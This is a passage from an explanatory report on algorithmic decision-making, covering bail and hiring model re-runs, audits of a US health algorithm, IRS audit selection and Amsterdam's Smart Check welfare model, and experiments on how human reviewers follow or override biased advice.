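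None of these shares shows whether defendants who pose the same risk have the same chance of release. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull studied this for New York's judges and then for an algorithm. They compare white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Let m be the proportion of all defendants who would miss court or be re-arrested. Their measure is then:

racial gap = (1 − m) × (gap in release rates among people who would comply) + m × (gap among people who would not)

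A racial gap can appear even if nobody intends it and the model isn't given data on race, because other facts in the file may be correlated with race.

Selective labels are a problem here as well, since nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) estimates what the misconduct rate would be if every defendant were released, using data on 268 judges who released defendants at very different rates. For each race, the paper plots the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, and extends the curve to a release rate of 100 percent. This gives an estimated misconduct rate of 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

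The judges released 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attribute about two-thirds of that gap, a little under 5 points, to unequal treatment of white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race to predict risk.

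The algorithm was built using the bail study's method, without race as an input, and its threshold was set to release as many people as the judges did. It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 points more often than for Black defendants. Among people with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 points. A simpler model, based on a widely used risk tool, left a gap of 6.7 points. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from two papers, but it suggests that the more accurate decision-maker also had the larger racial gap.

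Almost all of the model's gap in release rates between white and Black defendants comes from people who would go on to miss court or be re-arrested. The 2020 paper's estimates imply that the model would release about 65 percent of the white defendants in this group and 49 percent of the Black defendants. Among people who would have complied, the model would release Black defendants at nearly the same rate as white defendants, and the researchers could distinguish the gap from zero only at low release rates. The model's bias therefore consists mainly of mistaken leniency towards white defendants.

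Chouldechova proved that some conflict between fairness measures is unavoidable when groups have different base rates. The base rates here also include re-arrests, which depend partly on where the police look for crime.

### Two hiring algorithms with the same goal

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Hiring as Exploration*, using applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. The decision was whom to invite to a first interview.

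The researchers built two models to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would get an offer and accept it. The conventional model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance. It "exploits" what past data already show, so it favours the kinds of people the company has often hired. The other model also "explores", by giving extra credit to applicants whose chances are more uncertain. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20 percent, give or take 2 points, and another has 18 percent, give or take 8. The conventional model picks the first. The exploring model adds the margin of uncertainty to each estimate, which gives 22 and 26, and picks the second. It then learns from the outcome of that interview.

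| Who chooses the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose applicants who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. But the conventional model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Knowing only that an algorithm replaced recruiters is therefore not enough to predict whether the share would rise or fall. The exploring model still raised the share when Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs.

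Hiring outcomes exist only for people who got an interview, so the researchers checked the result in three ways. First, they found that among interviewed applicants, high scores from either model went with more hires, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with who was hired. Second, they estimated the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés, which is reasonable because recruiters had seen little besides the résumé. Third, they compared lenient and strict screeners, to whom the company had assigned applications at random. The strict screeners' choices did no better than the lenient ones', so the screeners did not seem to be spotting hidden talent.

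The weak point is that the model predicts who gets hired, which depends on the same company's interviewers. If they undervalue some group, the model's scores for that group will be too low as well. Li and colleagues found that employees with high scores also had better performance ratings and more promotions, but they had this data for only a small number of employees.

### More recent evidence

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions from Harris County, Texas, and supports the finding that judges are inconsistent. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76 percent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Small decision trees could reproduce most of the magistrates' decisions, though it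 took a different tree for each magistrate. The study doesn't test whether a model would have produced better outcomes.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes a study of the Public Safety Assessment, an existing tool that scores defendants' risk before trial. On its own, the tool made more errors than the judges in predicting re-offending, including more false positives, and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. So the New York results are evidence about a model that researchers built carefully from a very large local dataset, and a court that buys a ready-made score can't assume it will do as well.

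The New York and hiring models are also decision trees and regressions, so their results don't apply to language-model agents, which can be inconsistent.

### What the re-runs leave out

In each of these studies, someone chose the outcome the model would predict before the comparison began. In New York, a model trained to predict missed court dates would have reduced them by 24.7 percent and re-arrests for violent crime by 15 percent. A model trained to predict violent crime would have reduced missed court dates by only 2.5 percent but violent re-arrests by 43 percent. We cannot tell from the records which model is better. Bail is also unusually well suited to this kind of comparison, because the law specifies the outcome to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse.

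The simulations also assume that judges follow the model every time. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only a pilot could show the real effect, and they don't propose letting the algorithm decide alone. Judges who can override a model may lose much of the gain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

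Nobody in a re-run can appeal, ask for an explanation or refuse to carry out a decision, so these studies provide almost no evidence about checks. The Texas study comes closest. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of decisions didn't fit any good simple model of that magistrate. Manchanda and colleagues read the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of these decisions and found an explanation for every one. The database contained an error or left out charges from another county, or the magistrate had mentioned a detail of the case that the database had no place for.

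This doesn't contradict the New York finding, because a judge can have a reason for a decision and still predict badly. But a database error is different from a misleading impression in court, because a model would have used the wrong entry as if it were correct. In a fully automated process, the defendant would need to find the error himself and then find somebody with the power to correct it.

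## Audits of what deployed systems measure and whom they flag

The researchers in the bail and hiring studies built their own models, so they knew what each one predicted and could change it. Most systems in use belong to a company or a government agency, and outsiders see only the decisions. Auditors try to find out how such a system treats different groups, and why.

### What an auditor can establish

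Someone without inside access can test a system with pairs of files that differ only in one trait, such as race or sex. If the system doesn't use that trait, changing it won't change the score, so the test can miss bias. It would have missed the bias in an American health algorithm and in the US tax agency's audit selection, neither of which used race, and in an Amsterdam welfare model that used neither nationality nor sex.

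An auditor looking for this kind of bias needs the system's inputs and scores, and a record of what happened to people afterwards. She can compare scores with outcomes to check whether a given score means the same thing for each group. If she also has the inputs, she can train new models on the same data with a different target and see whether the gap shrinks. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, point out that researchers without this access can document a disparity but only guess at its cause.

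Even with access, auditors face the problem of selective labels where outcomes exist only for the people the system selected. An outcome may also be only another official's opinion, and an audit covers only the groups the auditor thinks to compare.

### A health programme that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

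Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3 percent. If they scored lower but above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider them.

Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the score that triggered automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

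The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who checked the system only against its own target would have passed it. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to a doctor, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination.

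To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real system probably couldn't achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year concerned, which no one could know in advance.

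For a fairer test, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the target they predicted, then looked at the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
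| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital could defend any of these targets. Choosing illness instead of total cost as the target nearly doubles the Black share of the top group and makes the model only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

The manufacturer chose cost as the target because the programme was partly meant to save money, insurance records measure cost well, and the rest of the industry predicted cost too. The hospital inherited that choice when it adopted the product. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) says this is common, because organisations that start to use AI rarely make all the important decisions about the system themselves.

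The hospital's doctors had a say in who joined the programme, which gave them a chance to check the bias, but they removed little or none of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Enrolling patients at random from among those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

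The researchers gained access through the hospital and contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Together they tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and it reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 percent. The results were published in October 2019, about four years after the last patient records. The paper describes the new version as a test and a plan for a later release, so it is not evidence that any hospital's software changed.

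### Tax audits that looked for one kind of mistake

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which relies partly on software to decide whose tax returns to audit, also chose a target that affected Black people more than others. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. They estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

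The estimate is a range because neither the IRS nor the researchers knew anyone's race. The researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods, which is wrong for many individuals, so they calculated limits between which the true gap should lie. They checked the assumptions behind these limits using some taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers accounted for 21 percent of these claims but 43 percent of the audits, according to ABC News' *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* (2024). Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underreporting do not fully explain the disparity.

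The explanation is mostly that the IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looked for wrongly claimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even when they exceed the tax owed. Imagine a plumber who hides much of his income, underpays his tax by $8,000 and also receives a $2,000 credit that he shouldn't get. A cleaner wrongly claims a $4,000 credit for her partner's child, who lives with her but doesn't count as hers under the rules. An agency that wants to find the most money in wrongly claimed credits will audit the cleaner, while one that wants to find the most unpaid tax of any kind will audit the plumber.

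The real data followed a similar pattern. Claimants who underreported the most tended to have business income and were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules about which children count. The researchers simulated both policies using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoided the selective labels problem. The simulation selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others when the aim was to find overclaimed credits, but at a lower rate when it was to find all underreported tax.

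The IRS could therefore have found more unpaid tax with the same number of audits, while auditing fewer Black claimants. But each audit would have cost more, because checking a business's income takes more work than asking a parent to mail some documents.

The IRS chose the target as a matter of policy, but it did so under pressure. According to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the Treasury's inspector general for taxes had all pushed the IRS to audit more of these claims. Budget cuts had also left the agency with fewer senior staff who could handle complicated returns. The bodies that oversee the IRS therefore helped cause the disparity by concentrating on one kind of error.

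Missing records probably made the gap worse. The IRS uses records such as birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and it is more likely to lack them for Black taxpayers, especially unmarried parents.

This study required the government's cooperation. Stanford HAI (2023) explains that in January 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with Stanford researchers, who published their first results two years later. The IRS told members of the team how it selects returns but did not let them publish the details, in case taxpayers used them to avoid audits. Other researchers therefore can't fully check the explanation.

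The IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to a senator in May 2023 that the agency's own early findings supported the conclusion, and that it was considering whether to look for a broader range of tax errors. He later announced that the IRS would substantially reduce audits by post of people claiming refundable credits from October 2023, and the agency also introduced a new system for scoring claims. In September 2024, however, the Treasury committee said it did not have the data to judge whether these changes would remove the disparity. Fewer audits mean that fewer Black taxpayers are audited, but the gap among claimants still depends on how the agency chooses whom to audit.

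### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam's officials knew how badly earlier Dutch systems had gone wrong, including the one behind the national childcare benefits scandal. In 2019 they began designing Smart Check, a system intended to be fair, to decide which welfare applications the city should investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

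Before Smart Check, caseworkers decided which applications to pass to the investigators. Smart Check would take over this first screening, but city employees would still investigate and make the final decision. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any past benefits, and excluded sex, nationality and age. The city also chose a type of model that makes it relatively easy to see how each fact affects the score.

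The team still had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, calculated several measures of fairness for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
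| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. This is a real-world example of the conflict that Chouldechova proved. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city also took the unusual step of measuring its caseworkers' errors in the same way. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. When the city tested the first model in May 2022, it found the opposite bias. The model was 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

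The data scientists tried to correct this by reweighting the past investigations they had trained the model on. Among justified investigations, they gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants, and they did the reverse among unjustified ones. This weakened the statistical link between non-Western applicants' circumstances and errors in their applications. In tests, the nationality gap almost disappeared, and the model appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

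In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city had wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them.

City staff made all the main design choices. They trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which had been justified, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such a high share of justified investigations will tend to predict too many of them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was also too low, which would have been easy to fix.

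The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, as the pilot was fairly small. The measurement is also uncertain, because the city's investigators decided which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. If the investigators were harder on one group, the audit would count some wrong flags against that group as correct.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project manager had wanted about another year to improve the model, but he accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model was not discriminating. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

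The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to leave age and some other facts out of the model. In March 2022 it called for the whole experiment to end, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway, and told the elected city council about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The committee was therefore a weak check, because it could improve the model but not stop it.

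Amsterdam handed over its model, code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked for them in January 2023. Lighthouse had spent two years pursuing similar material in an earlier investigation of another European city's welfare system. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city officials to run and received only the totals. They spent eight months on the tests and published the results in June 2025. They had to trust the officials' figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

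People who relied on the public register would have learned much less. In its entry there, *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam lists Smart Check as out of use. As of September 2025, the city still claimed in the entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it gave no results from the pilot. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied another welfare system through a Dutch city's register. With help from city staff, ombudsmen and campaigners, they identified dangers that the register alone did not reveal, such as claimants being unable to contest wrongful decisions.

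### Whether a fault that auditors can find gets fixed

Defenders of automation can reply that these audits partly support their case. Auditors measured the bias and traced much of it to particular choices, which would have been far harder with the private judgements of thousands of doctors or tax examiners. Their best example is the health algorithm, where changing the prediction target removed most of the measured gap in testing without changing the inputs or training method.

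But bias can go unnoticed unless someone tests for it. The manufacturer confirmed the bias using data it already held, so it could probably have found the problem without outsiders. France's social security agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. As of June 2025, campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with disabilities and people on low incomes. Rotterdam had never tested its welfare fraud model for bias either. It suspended the model after journalists found it was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

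Some faults are harder to fix than a badly chosen target. Amsterdam's correction worked in testing but then failed on new applicants. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), the researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, so some people have already suffered from it. At the IRS, the technical change was fairly simple, but the agency also needed money for more expensive audits and the willingness to resist pressure from Congress.

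These audits also can't show how common such biases are. They took place because a hospital shared its data, a president issued an order and a city was confident enough to open its files. Organisations that refuse access may well have worse systems.

The reply is more convincing as a comparison between software and people. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because it was biased and went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had also measured. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

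## Experiments on people asked to supervise a system

The usual response to worries about automated decisions is to have a person review them. Doctors who had a say in the American health programme removed little or none of the software's bias, but hospital records can't show what the doctors would have done without the software. In an experiment, researchers can randomly vary the advice that similar people get from the system and compare their decisions with those of people who got none.

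### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, describe two errors that can result. A person may fail to notice the system's mistake, or may follow the system without considering evidence that contradicts it. Suppose software scores the warehouse worker's disability claim. An official makes the first error if he doesn't notice that the software left out her back surgery. He makes the second if he refuses the claim because the score is low, without considering the surgeon's letter on his desk.

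People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and one cause is that people are less tolerant of an algorithm's errors than of another person's.

Counting how often reviewers agree with a system can't reveal either mistake, because a good reviewer should agree with correct recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, explains that this makes automation bias hard to prove, because an investigator needs to know what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, for example, that depends on which idea of fairness applies. Experimenters avoid this problem by using old cases with known outcomes or by deliberately biasing the advice.

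Green and Chen used old cases. They took the national records of felony defendants that Kleinberg and colleagues had used for their second test, and kept only defendants who had been free before trial, so they knew how each one had behaved. They trained a model on five facts about each defendant, such as age and previous arrests. Then they recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 25 short profiles and estimated the chance that the defendant would be re-arrested or miss court. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate. Participants could earn up to $2 extra for accuracy, according to this formula:

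reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. Someone who answered "50 percent" every time would score 0.75.

| Who made the predictions | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People who predicted without the score did barely better than someone who always answered "50 percent". Seeing the score improved people's predictions, but copying it would have improved them more. Of those who saw the score, 23.7 percent beat it over their 25 cases and 64.1 percent did worse.

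Participants were also poor judges of when to trust the score. More confident participants tended to be less accurate, and participants' opinion of the score's accuracy was unrelated to its actual accuracy in the cases they saw. They had only 25 cases to judge by, but a real reviewer may never find out how most cases ended. The experiment does not support the claim, often made by defenders of risk scores, that a judge can tell when to rely on them. Neither does the finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that most real judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

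### Copying the system's bias

Following the score was the right strategy in Green and Chen's experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the advice favours one race. It analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States about whom to interview for jobs such as housekeeper and nurse practitioner.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two of the candidates were white men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers had matched these four for quality, and used names and membership of student and ethnic associations to indicate race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. In the first round, participants chose without advice. In the other three, they saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI system, that were balanced, moderately biased or severely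 biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés.

The table shows the results for the better-paid jobs. A participant favoured white candidates if two of the three people chosen were white.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | evenly split | 49% |
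| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference of their own in these jobs, but then reproduced whichever preference the system had, resisting slightly when the bias was severe. In the low-paid jobs, they also moved a long way towards the severely biased advice, though not quite as far.

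The design made the system's recommendations easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants never had to reject a better candidate to accept the advice, and choosing the two recommended men already gave most of the places to those men's racial group. The experiment shows that people fail to correct a racial pattern in the advice. It does not show that they would accept a bad recommendation, because the system never recommended the unqualified candidate.

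Having a low opinion of the advice did little to protect participants from its bias. For the better-paid jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percent less likely to favour white candidates when the advice was severely biased against those candidates. People who said the advice wasn't important to their decision mostly resisted severe bias that matched common stereotypes, which place white candidates in well-paid jobs and others in low-paid ones. When the severe bias went against those stereotypes, their choices changed by 49 percent on average. Wilson and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that reviewers may catch a familiar prejudice and miss an unfamiliar one introduced by software.

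The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of some borrowed money to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict how well each applicant had done.

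Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group had no advice, and another had advice from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. The last group had advice from a "generic" model that included both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

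The professionals gave little weight to either model. Even when the model gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. The Commission's own account (EU Policy Lab, 2024) also says the overseers largely ignored the advice.

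But the generic model still changed who was chosen. Professionals without advice tended to favour women, while those who used the generic model favoured men. It also made them less likely to choose Italians. A weak influence can change who is chosen if it always favours the same group. If a system prefers the man in each of 1,000 evenly matched pairs of a man and a woman, and reviewers accept its choice 55 percent of the time, men get 550 of the jobs and women get 450. A manager who saw that reviewers had rejected 450 recommendations might well conclude that they were an excellent check on the system.

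### Adding a bias through overrides

Reviewers can also add bias to a fair system if they correct its mistakes more often for some people than for others. Suppose fraud software wrongly flags 100 local and 100 foreign claimants, and a reviewer clears 40 of the local claimants and 20 of the foreign ones. The reviewer is a useful check, because wrongful accusations fall from 200 to 140, but 80 of the people still accused are foreign and 60 are local. An audit of the software alone would not detect this disparity.

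Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for a related tendency they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more than the expert's, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

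The second study, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, produced the same result. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They again found no automation bias, but selective adherence did not replicate. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

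Selective adherence appeared in only one of the two studies that tested for it, so the lack of automation bias is the more reliable finding. It means only that people trusted the algorithm no more than they trusted a human expert, and they could have trusted both too much.

Green and Chen found something similar in their bail experiment. They measured how much the score influenced people's estimates for each defendant:

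influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here t is the average estimate from people who saw the score, c is the average from people who didn't, and r is the score itself. If people without the score estimate 30 percent, the score is 50 percent, and people who see it estimate 42 percent, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The measured influence averaged 0.61.

When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about the same for Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. People also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30 percent of predictions, compared with 22 percent for white defendants) and below it less often (29 percent, compared with 37 percent).

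These differences had only a small effect on the estimates. When the score was higher, seeing it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. That gap of about one point was statistically significant in only one of Green and Chen's two tests. False positive rates moved towards the score's own lower rates by about the same proportion for both races, though the rate for Black defendants was still twice the rate for white defendants.

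Some of the bias came from counting the same facts twice. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, which the score already took into account. Black defendants had longer records on average, so this raised their estimates more often. Once the researchers accounted for such facts, a defendant's race had no significant relationship with how people departed from the score. A judge who thinks the software is too lenient on defendants with long records could produce the same pattern without meaning to.

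Dutch police officers also followed advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave officers recommendations from a mock crime-prediction system. The officers trusted and followed the advice when it agreed with their professional intuition. The researchers point out that this could protect people from a faulty system. It also means that a fair system may not correct a prejudiced officer.

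Gaudeul and colleagues likewise conclude that the professionals in their experiment overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, but their measurements support a narrower claim. Before choosing, participants had said what kinds of applicants they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices just as much without advice as with either model. The professionals therefore kept their biases when they used the fair model, but the model didn't strengthen them. Professionals without advice discriminated against men. Those who used the fair model showed no such bias, though they were still biased over nationality.

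The model was also "fair" only in the sense that it left out gender and nationality. As with the health algorithm, leaving out such attributes doesn't rule out bias against a group, so someone who followed the model faithfully might still have discriminated.

Scores may also change how much risk people will accept. In an invited talk at the NeurIPS conference, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen described experiments on bail and lending in which seeing a risk score made participants more averse to risk. If officials respond the same way, a new score could lead them to refuse more people bail or loans even if nobody decided to lower the risk threshold for refusal.

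### What the participants had at stake

Many of these participants had never made such decisions for a living. Green and Chen's participants were members of the public, and those in Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment typically had only a little hiring experience, although the more experienced ones were just as easily influenced. The Joint Research Centre's professionals followed advice much less than either group, which might be because of their training or because of the task. They saw detailed grades for two applicants who differed in several ways, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had little time and were choosing between equally qualified applicants.

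Participants also had little at stake. They could gain a few dollars or euros, and their decisions sent no defendant to jail. A real judge may worry that a person she releases against the software's advice will commit a murder. That worry could make her check the case more carefully, or make her follow the score because doing so is easier to defend. Experiments in which participants face no appeal, press criticism or risk of dismissal can't show which is more likely.

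The Joint Research Centre also interviewed 13 of its participants. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers are too few to generalise from, but a reviewer with this attitude might correct a mistake about one applicant and still do nothing about a target or threshold that treats thousands of people unfairly. The experiments on bail, hiring and lending don't test whether people would challenge a target or threshold, because participants could only accept or reject individual recommendations. They couldn't switch the system off or report a fault to someone who could repair it.

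The people being judged had no part in the review either. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, the philosopher Ji (2026) argues that research on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system, when it matters more whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A practical reason to agree is that the claimant whose form recorded no foot problems could have told any reviewer that he or she had no foot, a fact that even a careful reading of the form would not have revealed.

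### Attempts to make reviewers better

An employer might begin by warning reviewers that a system is biased. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants who used the generic model received such a warning, but they followed the model just as often as others followed the fair one. This is discouraging, but no group used the generic model without a warning, so the warning may still have reduced how often participants followed it.

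Explaining a system's advice has also had disappointing results. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the advice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed how each fact about an applicant affected the grade. Professionals using the generic model could see plus signs next to "male" and minus signs next to "female", but the model still shifted their choices towards men. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations did reduce over-reliance, but the benefit depended on the kind of explanation and was greater when the task was difficult.

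Wilson and colleagues tested a form of training. Half the participants took an implicit association test before they saw any résumés, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into pairs, for example "white" with "high status", and many employers use it in courses on unconscious bias. Taking it first made choices less stereotypical. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs rose by about 13 percent, and preference for Asian candidates in low-paid jobs fell by about the same amount.

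This is limited evidence for a remedy. The order of the tasks affected how participants treated the two kinds of job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The reported effect is also on stereotypical choices in general, not specifically on resistance to biased advice. Participants chose résumés within minutes of taking the test, whereas a recruiter might take a course once a year. Participants' test scores didn't predict their decisions, so simply drawing attention to stereotypes may be what helped.

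Another approach is to ask reviewers for their own decision before they see the output. Ji mentions such "cognitive forcing functions", design features that prompt people to consider a recommendation more carefully. In Green and Chen's bail experiment, 156 participants described how they had used the score, which offers a hint about how well this approach works.

| What participants said they did | Number | Average reward |
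|---|---|---|
| Started from the score | 79 | 0.79 |
| Made their own judgement, then considered the score | 58 | 0.79 |
| Followed the score completely | 10 | 0.81 |
| Ignored the score | 9 | 0.77 |

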